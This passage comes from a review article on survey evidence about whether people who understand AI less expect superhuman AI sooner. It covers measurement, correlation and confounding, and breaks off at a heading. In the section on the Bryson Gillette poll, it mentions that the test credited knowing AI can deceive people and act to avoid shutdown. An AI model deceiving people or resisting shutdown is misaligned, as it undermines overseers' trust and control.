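# Does lower technical understanding of AI go with the belief that superhuman AI is imminent?

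## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform people at many tasks. Computer scientists, company heads, professional forecasters and the general public disagree about whether and how soon AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks. Researchers have asked these groups for predictions since at least 2012, and the answers range from a few years to never. People who expect superhuman AI soon and people who expect it late or never accuse each other of not understanding the technology.

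According to sceptics, the less people know about AI, the sooner they expect it to surpass humans. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, comes close to saying this in *Don't Believe The Hype!*, a letter in the November 12 issue of his newsletter, The Batch (2025). He was answering an 18-year-old who feared that AI would leave him no meaningful work by the time he graduated. Ng wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), popularly defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is "still decades away or longer". He blamed hype with some truth in it for making this hard for "nontechnical people" to see. His own experience offers an explanation. One of his teams built a decent AI résumé screener, but only after a lot of customization, which people who have only watched a demonstration never see. In its strongest form, the claim is that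 people at every level of knowledge, from novice to specialist, expect a longer wait as they learn more about AI.

The opposite claim is that people who know the newest systems best expect superhuman AI soonest. Some support for it comes from an April 2026 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Karpathy saw a growing gap between people who had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and people who pay for the newest agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and use them for programming, mathematics or research. In his example, OpenAI's voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while its paid coding model spent an hour coherently restructuring a whole code base. Willison adds that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which few of its users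 would guess. Karpathy was writing about how impressed people are with AI, and he gave no dates. His observation implies the opposite claim if we also assume that people who see faster progress expect superhuman AI sooner.

### Near, dangerous, and worth fearing now

Both camps tend to conflate the beliefs that superhuman AI is near, that it is dangerous, and that people should fear it now. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an early form of the sceptics' claim. He told readers to relax about malevolent AI because the worry, which he noticed among prominent people "in tech but not AI", came partly from misjudging how far off such machines are. But whether to fear superhuman AI now depends on a forecast of when it will arrive, a judgement about what it would do if it existed, and how long it would take to prepare.

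People hold different combinations of beliefs about whether superhuman AI is near and whether it is dangerous. In the news agency report *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt says he "can understand" fears of an uncontrollable machine, but he thinks computers will take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do. He worries far more about discrimination by current systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, wants serious planning even if AGI comes much later than company heads predict. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, describes superhuman AI as both near and dangerous in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models.

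A survey can separate beliefs about when superhuman AI will arrive from beliefs about how dangerous it would be by asking about each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. To measure beliefs about danger, they told respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task will eventually exist, and then to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who expects such machines in 2030 and someone who expects them in 2130 could both give that answer. Answers to questions about "concern" are harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may call a scenario concerning because they think it would be disastrous, likely, or both.

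Of the 671 researchers in the same survey who answered the question, 10.7% attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, and another 44% did so "to a large extent". These answers are about worry and don't show whether the worried people also expect superhuman AI too soon.

### Four measures of technical understanding

Technical understanding, meaning knowledge of how AI systems are built and how they work, has no natural unit of measurement. Researchers use one of four substitutes: a person's rating of their own understanding, a test score, a degree or publication record, or a job working on the newest systems.

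Self-rating is the simplest measure of technical understanding because it takes only one survey question. But it mostly records what Markus and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, following older research, call a "feeling of knowing". Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies whose participants had both rated their own AI literacy and taken a test of it. The correlation between the two was 0.055, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The evidence is limited because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest contains an unresolved discrepancy in its statistics. Even so, the upper end of Verí's 95% confidence interval is only 0.156. If a poll links self-rated knowledge to early predicted dates for superhuman AI, it may therefore be measuring the effect of confidence rather than understanding.

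Tests avoid that problem but have others. AICOS-S, a 12-question test of AI literacy that Verí reviews, has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. The median adult gets 8 questions right, and 11 is enough to reach roughly the top 15%, so only one point is left to separate a well-read amateur from an engineer who trains frontier models. Such a test can rank the general public but is nearly useless for ranking specialists. It can also miss practical skill. In Bogart and colleagues' *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), scores on a knowledge-based test were only weakly related to performance on one applied task in a competition. They predicted performance less well overall than scores on a scenario-based test, but were better at predicting how well competitors explained their choices in writing.

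A degree or a list of publications is easy to check and defines a clear group. Grace and colleagues, for instance, invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. But AI is a wide field. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, observes that much research goes into programs for very specialised jobs, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. Someone who has published a paper on mammograms may not have followed the latest language models. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. A publication record also doesn't establish skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents.

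The remaining measure is work on the newest systems, which comes closest to what Karpathy had in mind. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the leaders of AI companies have the most visibility into the next generation of models and the most knowledge of the technology, but that they are also "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and want to raise money. Employment at a frontier lab therefore reflects temperament and financial interest as well as knowledge. It is also a coarse measure, since labs employ lawyers and sales staff in addition to the people who train models.

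The same people can rank differently on the four measures. A professor who has published for thirty years may never have given a coding agent a task that would take a person a day, and a self-taught programmer who does so daily may be unable to explain how the model was trained. The claim that people who understand AI expect superhuman AI later could therefore be true on one measure and false on another.

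### Asking for a date

In this field, a timeline is the date by which a person expects some level of AI, or the probability they give of its arriving by a certain date. Interviewers commonly ask for one either by fixing the years and asking for probabilities (how likely is it within 10, 20 or 50 years?) or by fixing the probabilities and asking for years (by when is it 10%, 50% or 90% likely?). The two forms produce different answers, even though in principle they measure the same belief. Grace and colleagues gave each form to a random half of their respondents. Those who received fixed probabilities gave machines an even chance of surpassing humans at every task within 17 years, while those who received fixed years gave an even chance within 34 years. Earlier surveys had shown the same effect, and nobody knows which form is more accurate. If pollsters asked the public in one form and researchers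 in the other, the wording alone could produce a 17-year gap between the two groups.

The next choice is how to summarise the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, giving both question forms equal weight. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's report on their 2012 and 2013 polls of several groups, gives medians and means instead. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because a few very late dates raise a mean much more than a median. "Never" has no numerical value, so any calculation that needs a number for each answer has to leave out the most sceptical respondents.

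A survey can ask whether AGI will arrive at all before asking when. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming they do. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, the overall probability by that year is 40% (half of 80%), not 50%. The panel also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if AGI arrives, so the overall probability reaches 50% some time in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may belong to different people.

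All of this assumes that respondents have the same event in mind. Three terms recur in the surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that match or beat humans at nearly all tasks. AGI means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Each survey words these definitions differently. The table's wording for superintelligence comes from a 2016 poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which Walsh describes.

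| Term | What respondents read | Survey | Year for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| HLMI | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2116 |
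| AGI | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superintelligence | An intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" | Etzioni, 2016 | Broad time bands only |

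The two HLMI questions set very different standards, since a machine as good as a typical worker in most professions may be far from beating every worker at everything. The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is more puzzling, because the answers come from the same survey and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons but do not know which is right. One is that respondents had to think through particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date for full automation. Whatever the cause, changing a question's wording can move the forecast date further than most differences between groups of people.

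*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products include it; and when it begins to change the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. When a pollster asks about AI surpassing humans, the public may picture the third moment and researchers the first. The two groups would then give different dates even if they agreed on when each moment will come.

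### Correlation

Once each person has a score for knowledge and an expected wait in years, the usual summary is the correlation coefficient, written r. For each person, the analyst takes the distance of the knowledge score x from its average and the distance of the wait y from its average, and multiplies the two. The sum of these products, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is r:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

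If r is 1, all the points lie on a rising straight line. If it is −1, they lie on a falling one, and if it is 0, there is no straight-line trend. If people who know less expect superhuman AI sooner, as the sceptics hold, r is positive, because the expected wait increases with knowledge. If Karpathy's observation also applies to predicted dates, r is negative, at least among people who already know a good deal.

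The square of the correlation coefficient, r, is the share of the variance (the spread of the answers around their average) that a straight line accounts for. In one study that Verí reviews, two tests of AI knowledge correlated at 0.58, so each accounts for about a third of the variance in the other. A correlation of 0.2 between knowledge and timelines would account for 4%. Even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant in a large sample. Verí calculates that an r of 0.05 among 2,131 people gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correlation accounts for only 0.25% of the variance.

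A coefficient near zero can also mislead, because r measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge has three levels, with equally many people at each. People at levels 1 and 3 expect to wait 10 years for superhuman AI, and people at level 2 expect to wait 30. The average level is 2 and the average wait is 16⅔ years. Multiplying each level's difference from the average level by its difference from the average wait gives (−1) × (−6⅔) = 6⅔ at level 1, 0 × 13⅓ = 0 at level 2, and 1 × (−6⅔) = −6⅔ at level 3. These products add up to zero, so r is zero, even though a person's expected wait can be predicted perfectly from their level.

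In this imaginary population, Ng and Karpathy are both right, but about different parts of the scale. A study of levels 1 and 2 alone would find a perfect positive correlation, and a study of levels 2 and 3 alone would find a perfect negative one. The correlation also depends on how many people are at each level. With 80 people at level 1, 18 at level 2 and 2 at level 3, the same three waits give an r of 0.79. Real samples of the public look more like this one because they include very few frontier lab staff, so a strong positive correlation in such a sample would be almost no evidence about the top of the scale. Studies can avoid this problem by including enough people at each level of knowledge and reporting the average wait for each.

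### Why a gap between groups does not show a cause

When a group that knows more about AI gives later dates, as Walsh's AI researchers did compared with readers of a news website, knowledge may not be the reason. A confounder, which is a third factor that affects both knowledge and belief, can create a correlation between them or hide one. Place of education could be one. Among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Two groups with different shares of such people would give different dates even if they knew equally much about AI.

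Survey dates can also distort the comparison. In 2022 the aggregate forecast of researchers for HLMI was 2060, and a little over a year later it was 2047. Anyone comparing researchers surveyed in 2022 with members of the public polled in late 2023 could mistake the effect of a year's news for the effect of a difference in knowledge. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing, and two separately run surveys can differ in all three.

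People's beliefs about AI can also affect how much they learn about it. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take a job at a company that is putting large resources into them. They would already expect superhuman AI soon when they arrived, and would then gain inside knowledge, so the two would appear together in a survey. Universities could similarly end up with more skeptics if people who doubt present techniques prefer to stay there and work on something else.

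Differences in knowledge cannot fully explain why some people expect AGI sooner than others. Sarma and colleagues note that even people at the same organisation, with similar training and the same evidence, often disagree widely about when AGI will come and how risky it is.

The cleanest test would be an experiment. A researcher would teach a randomly chosen half of a large sample how current systems work and what they can do, then ask everyone when they expect superhuman AI. Random selection would spread optimists, Asian graduates and newspaper readers evenly over the two halves, so a clear difference in dates could be attributed to the teaching. The result would depend on the lessons, though, because a course on the failures of language models and a week with a paid coding agent might push people in opposite directions. A weaker method is to question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting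 Research Institute did this with 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. This method holds constant where people studied and what they were like to begin with, but everyone is exposed to the news between rounds, so a researcher would still have to compare those who learned a lot in that time with those who learned little.

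## Knowledge of AI and expected dates within the general public

Researchers seldom ask the public both how much they know about AI and when they expect it to match or surpass humans. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked both questions in Sweden for *When Will AI Transform Society?*. Between June and October 2024 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 (25%) completed it. They warn that respondents may differ from the rest in their interest in AI or knowledge of it.

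Respondents rated their own knowledge of the development of AI and its possible impact on society on a four-point scale from "none at all" to "very good". Like any self-rating, this partly measures confidence. The question also covers more than technical understanding, since a journalist who writes about AI and jobs could honestly choose "very good" without knowing how a neural network learns.

Respondents then said whether AI would bring about each of six developments. Those who answered yes estimated how long it would take, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The last two columns of the table show how the expected wait correlates with self-rated knowledge and with age, using people's ranks instead of their raw answers. A positive number means that people who rate their knowledge higher, or older people, tend to expect a longer wait.

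| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within 10 years | Knowledge and wait | Age and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 82.6% | 57.3% | −0.062 | −0.069 |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | −0.024 | −0.127 |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | −0.026 | −0.037 |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | −0.049 | −0.070 |
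| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 0.144 | −0.190 |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 0.019 | −0.119 |

Only a minority of Swedes expected either of the two developments that resemble superhuman AI. Oddly, more expected superintelligence beyond human control than machines that can do every job. Perhaps they pictured software that can outwit governments but can't do manual work. The superintelligence question also combines beliefs about progress and danger, so someone who expects an obedient superintelligence next year has to answer no.

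Self-rated knowledge was almost unrelated to the dates people gave. For machines that do all jobs, the item closest to HLMI, the correlation was 0.019. The only statistically significant correlation with knowledge was 0.144, for uncontrollable superintelligence. More knowledge went with later dates, as the sceptics predict, but 0.144 squared is 0.021, so knowledge accounts for only about 2% of the variance in people's rank order. If we picked two of these respondents at random and ignored ties, the one who rated their knowledge higher would give the later date about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no relation.

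A result of this size could be due to chance. If knowledge were unrelated to all six dates, and the six answers were independent, at least one correlation would still pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower, because people who expect one development soon tend to expect the others soon too. Fors Connolly and colleagues conclude that people with more expertise expect advanced AI later, but one weak correlation out of six is not much evidence for that.

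### Adjusting for age

Age may also account for some of the apparent link between knowledge and later dates. Older Swedes rated their knowledge lower than younger ones did (correlation −0.314), and among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, the older ones expected it sooner (correlation −0.190).

A partial correlation estimates what remains of a link between two things once a third is held constant. Call the correlation between knowledge and wait a, between knowledge and age b, and between age and wait c. The partial correlation is then:

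(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

The product bc is the part of the correlation that age would create on its own. It equals (−0.314) × (−0.190) = 0.060, more than a third of the original 0.144. Subtracting it leaves 0.084, and dividing by √(0.901 × 0.964) = 0.932 gives a partial correlation of 0.09. After this adjustment for age, knowledge accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Roughly 318 people expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and with a sample of that size the partial correlation has a p-value of about 0.11, so it is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, from about −0.02 to 0.20, includes zero as well as correlations a little stronger than the unadjusted 0.144.

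This adjusted figure is calculated from the paper's rounded rank correlations and does not appear in the paper itself. Those correlations may not all describe the same people. The one between knowledge and age probably covers nearly the whole sample, while the two that involve dates cover about a third. A proper calculation would need the raw data. For machines that do all jobs, the same adjustment changes the correlation from 0.019 to −0.02, which is just as close to zero.

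### People who answer "never"

Two-thirds of the Swedish respondents said that AI would not lead to uncontrollable superintelligence, so they were not asked for a date. The correlation of 0.144 almost certainly leaves them out. Fors Connolly and colleagues do not say so outright, but they mark the correlation as significant at the 5% level and not at the 1% level, which fits a sample of about 318 people. Among all 937 who answered the question about superintelligence, a correlation of 0.144 would easily have been significant at the 1% level.

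The median answer for when superintelligence will arrive depends on whether people who answered "never" are included. Among those who gave a period, the median was 11 to 15 years. For the whole sample, it was "never", if "never" counts as the latest possible date.

Leaving out people who answer "never" can also reverse a comparison between groups. In an invented example, a survey covers 100 well-informed and 100 poorly informed people. Of the well-informed, 50 answer "never", 20 expect superintelligence within ten years and 30 expect it later. Of the poorly informed, 80 answer "never", 12 expect it within ten years and 8 expect it later. Among people who give a date, 40% of the well-informed and 60% of the poorly informed expect it within ten years, so the poorly informed seem more likely to think it imminent. Among all respondents, however, the figures are 20% of the well-informed and 12%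 of the poorly informed. The claim that ignorance goes with a belief in imminent superhuman AI is about everyone, including people who answer "never", so the comparison that includes them is the better test.

The paper has no direct comparison of knowledge with "never" answers, but its analysis of belief classes gives some indication of which way the Swedish result would move. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of yes and no answers. They applied it to five questions, leaving out the one about all jobs.

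Optimists were the largest class, at 47% of respondents. Nearly all of them expected medical advances (96%) and most expected better living standards (60%), while few expected mass unemployment (21%), damage to democracy (14%) or uncontrollable superintelligence (11%). Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of them also expected medical advances (81%), but about two-thirds or more expected each of the three harms, including uncontrollable superintelligence (65%). The remaining 11% were sceptics who doubted that AI would change much for better or worse. Only a third of them expected medical advances, and none expected better living standards.

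People who rated their knowledge as good or very good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, after adjustment for age, gender and education. Self-rated knowledge was not clearly associated with being an optimist rather than an ambivalent. People with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic.

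So Swedes who claimed more knowledge were less likely to dismiss AI altogether. But the optimists and the sceptics hardly differed on superintelligence. The overall share of 34% implies that about 11% of the sceptics expected it, the same as among the optimists. Knowledge also did not clearly predict membership of the class that did expect superintelligence. People who claimed a good knowledge of AI were therefore probably about as likely to answer "never" as those who did not.

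If "never" was equally common at all levels of AI knowledge, counting it as the latest date would shrink the correlation from 0.144 to roughly 0.02, because two-thirds of the sample would share one answer unrelated to knowledge. This estimate is sensitive to that assumption. If the more knowledgeable half of the sample answered "never" ten percentage points less often than the other half, the correlation would fall by about 0.1 and turn negative. If they answered it ten points more often, the correlation would rise by about 0.1 and support the sceptics about as strongly as the published result does.

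### Americans with computing or engineering degrees

Asking how likely an event is by a given year avoids the problem, because someone who thinks it will never happen can answer 0%. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put such a question to 2,000 American adults in 2018 and reported the answers in *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Respondents estimated the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table compares the 195 who had a degree in computer science or engineering with the 1,805 who did not.

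| HLMI by | Degree | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Yes | 30% | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| 2028 | No | 30% | 54% | 55% | 70% |
| 2038 | Yes | 50% | 70% | 67% | 88% |
| 2038 | No | 50% | 70% | 71% | 88% |
| 2068 | Yes | 50% | 73% | 69% | 97% |
| 2068 | No | 70% | 88% | 81% | 98% |

People with these degrees expected HLMI slightly later. Their median forecast for 2028 was four percentage points lower than that of people without such a degree. The median for people without one was 16 points higher for 2038 than for 2028, and at that rate a four-point difference corresponds to two or three years. The two groups' answers overlap almost completely for the earlier dates. The middle half of each group gave answers between 30% and 70% for 2028, and between 50% and 88% for 2038. If the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, having such a degree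 accounts for about half a percent of the variance in the 2028 forecasts.

The groups' forecasts differ more for 2068. A quarter of the people with degrees put the chance of HLMI within 50 years at 50% or less, while a quarter of everyone else put it at 70% or less. Many people with degrees were as confident as the general public, but a larger minority doubted that such machines would come in their lifetimes. Asking only people who expect HLMI for a date would have missed much of this doubt.

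These answers fit the sceptics' claim, but the effect is small, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from knowledge. The comparison does not adjust for age, sex or income, and the degree is a loose measure of technical understanding because it groups civil engineers with machine-learning specialists. Another part of the same survey shows that the choice of measure can matter. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, Zhang and Dafoe relate people's background to their support for developing AI, holding other characteristics constant. Experience of computer science or programming raised support by 0.30 standard deviations, but a degree in computer science or engineering raised it by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Expected dates might also be more closely related to programming experience than to a degree.

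Zhang and Dafoe also found that the public as a whole, including people with these degrees, expected HLMI sooner than AI researchers did. Within the public, having one of these degrees made far less difference to the expected date.

### AI as magic

If the sceptics are right that ignorance makes superhuman AI seem close, one possible reason is that a machine looks more powerful to people who don't understand how it works. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found evidence for part of this idea in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They measured AI literacy with two multiple-choice tests. For one, they collected 47 possible questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation, then cut these to 25 after advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. For the other, they gave two chatbots a published list of 17 AI literacy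 skills, had each chatbot write a question for every skill, and kept the better question for each.

Their main outcome was receptivity, meaning a person's inclination to use AI. People who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it, although most people in polls the researchers ran beforehand had guessed the opposite. In one study, 1,006 adults chosen to resemble the US population took the 25-question test, on which the median score was 13. They then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe, writing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. Each additional correct answer went with a preference for AI that was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.32, which means that test scores account for 10% of the variance in preference, far more than knowledge accounts for in the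 Swedish dates.

Low scorers were also more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically explained part of their greater willingness to use AI. Tully and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how a program predicts which jokes are funny imagine that it has a sense of humour and are awed, while people who know that it matches patterns in data are less impressed. As this explanation implies, the effect depended on the task. In a later study, low scorers preferred AI more than high scorers did for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, and less for other tasks.

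Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, not forecasts, so their work doesn't show whether people who see AI as magical expect superhuman AI sooner because they see no obvious limit to what it will do next year. Another of their results suggests the opposite. In a study of 1,000 people recruited online, they asked how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article, driving a car and flying a plane. Low scorers rated it as less capable. The implied correlation between score and rated capability was 0.15, about as strong as the Swedish link between knowledge and later dates for superintelligence. If people judge how far away superhuman AI is by starting from what they think AI can do today, low scorers should expect it later.

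A person with little knowledge of AI can find it magical and still think it is not very good. Awe might lead them to expect superhuman AI sooner, and a low estimate of its present ability might lead them to expect it later, but this research cannot show which effect is larger. It does explain why an engineer who meets an awestruck novice might assume that the novice expects superhuman AI soon, when the novice may only want help with a task such as writing a poem.

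### Recent American polls

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The research firm Bryson Gillette presented the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The presentation is unusual because it breaks down beliefs about superhuman AI by respondents' scores on a knowledge test as well as by how they rated their own knowledge. The pollsters described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, then asked whether developers would build it or whether something, such as government action, would prevent it.

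| Measure of knowledge | Level | Superhuman AI will come | Something will prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Low (0–7 of 16) | 54% | 31% |
| Test score | Moderate (8–11) | 66% | 24% |
| Test score | High (12–16) | 77% | 15% |
| Self-rating | No knowledge | 57% | 20% |
| Self-rating | Basic understanding | 70% | 17% |
| Self-rating | Working knowledge | 70% | 24% |
| Self-rating | Advanced or expert | 59% | 36% |

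People who scored higher on the test were more likely to expect superhuman AI, with a gap of 23 percentage points between the lowest and highest groups. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the sceptics were right. Age explains little of the gap. High scorers were somewhat older than average, but adults aged 55 or over were only six points more likely than younger adults to expect superhuman AI.

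Belief in superhuman AI was highest among the people who did best on the test, but self-ratings produced a different pattern. Belief was highest among people who claimed a basic or working knowledge and lower among those who called themselves advanced or expert. People in this last group answered much like those with the lowest test scores, and Bryson Gillette noticed the same resemblance in their opinions on regulation. These results fit Verí's finding that self-rated and tested AI literacy barely correlate. A pollster who relied on self-ratings alone could have wrongly concluded that experts among the public doubt superhuman AI.

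But the test measures awareness of what AI can do, which is what Karpathy thought free users lacked, more than knowledge of how AI works. Respondents scored points for knowing that AI could already recommend films, translate correctly, deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and that it could not feel genuine emotion or run a successful company. Someone with a low opinion of current AI therefore tends to score badly, and would also tend to doubt that superhuman AI is coming, so part of the relation between the score and the belief is built into the test.

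The table also shows only whether people expect superhuman AI, not when. Bryson Gillette asked for dates too, but the published results don't break them down by knowledge. High scorers were about twice as likely as low scorers to rate expert-level AI as very likely to lead to superhuman AI. This weakly suggests that high scorers expect earlier dates, but a person can expect superhuman AI to follow soon after expert-level AI and still place both in 2060.

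The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of all respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. They had just read that companies intended to build it and that many AI researchers thought the transition from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. This may have led them to give earlier dates, and it gave people who knew little about AI some of the information that the others already had.

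Polls with other wordings produced very different numbers. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in a report for the polling company Public First, asked Americans when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely. In that poll, 55% expected one by the end of the 2030s, including 28% who thought it already existed. A year later, Public First (2025) found that just over 21% expected AGI before the end of the decade. "AGI" and "as smart as a human" probably suggest different things to people, since a change of mind would not easily explain why fewer people expected AGI within about five years than had thought AI already matched humans. In the 2024 poll, over 40% thought that an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Someone who holds that view can know a great deal about language models and still choose a very late date.

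People who think that human-level AI has already arrived have the shortest possible timeline, so if most of them know little about AI, they would be the best evidence for the sceptics' claim. Dupont, Ali and colleagues also found that 32% of Americans felt confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. They did not report dates separately for this group, so it is unclear whether its members are more or less likely than others to say that AI has already caught up.

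Pollsters more often divide people by how much they use AI, which is easier to ask about but is a poor measure of technical understanding. In a YouGov survey from April 2026, 41% of daily AI users knew that "LLM" stands for large language model, compared with 34% of all adults. In one of the studies by Tully and colleagues, people with lower test scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. High scorers in the Bryson Gillette poll used AI about as much as adults in general, though low scorers were more likely never to have tried it.

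Even so, expected dates broken down by how often people use AI would help to test Karpathy's observation, which concerned experience with the newest systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed American adults in the spring of 2026 and again that summer, including 1,241 people both times, and divided the answers by how often people used AI. It asked about AI's effects on jobs, news, privacy and local data centres, but not when AI would match or surpass humans. If it had asked that both times, it could have shown whether people's expected dates changed after they began to use AI heavily.

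## AI researchers compared with the public

In January and February 2017, Walsh put the same question about HLMI to AI researchers and to members of the public. The AI experts were 200 authors of papers at two selective AI conferences. The robotics experts were 101 people who had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society for robotics. The non-experts were 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website with articles from the university sector. They all read Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires a machine to match a typical human in most professions, and then gave the dates by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. These were the median answers:

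| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The median reader expected an even chance of HLMI within 22 years, compared with 44 years for the median AI expert and 48 for the median robotics expert. The direction of this gap fits the sceptics' claim. All three groups answered the same question within about two weeks of each other, so differences in wording or recent news can't explain the gap.

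The experts' dates for a 90% chance are less reliable. Respondents chose from a list that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh calculated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. The list had no date later than 2100, so the medians of 2109 and 2118 must depend on some further assumption. The answers do show that at least half of the experts thought a 90% chance of HLMI would take until after 2100 or never come.

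The readers were not typical members of the public. They found the survey through a link at the end of an article that discussed a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, and a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over. Those who followed the link were probably already interested in AI, and reading about one of its successes may have made HLMI seem closer. They were also unusually well educated (85% had a degree) and well off (40% reported an income of $100,000 or more). Walsh's survey therefore compares specialists with educated, interested amateurs, and doesn't show what people who ignore AI believed in 2017. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey provides some reassurance, because it also found that Americans in general expected HLMI sooner than researchers did.

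Before giving dates, Walsh's respondents judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. On average, the readers picked 36.5, the AI experts 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. The readers and the AI experts differed by about half a standard deviation, so many readers picked fewer occupations than many AI experts did. People who expected HLMI early also tended to think more jobs were at risk.

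The size of the gap also depends on which researchers the readers are compared with. The readers' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2039, is only a year earlier than the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom got from people working in AI a few years before. Walsh notes that the largest group in that older survey came from a conference on AGI, and that this group was the most eager to reply and typically gave earlier dates than the others. As he had expected, researchers outside that specialty were more cautious.

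### Two years to AGI

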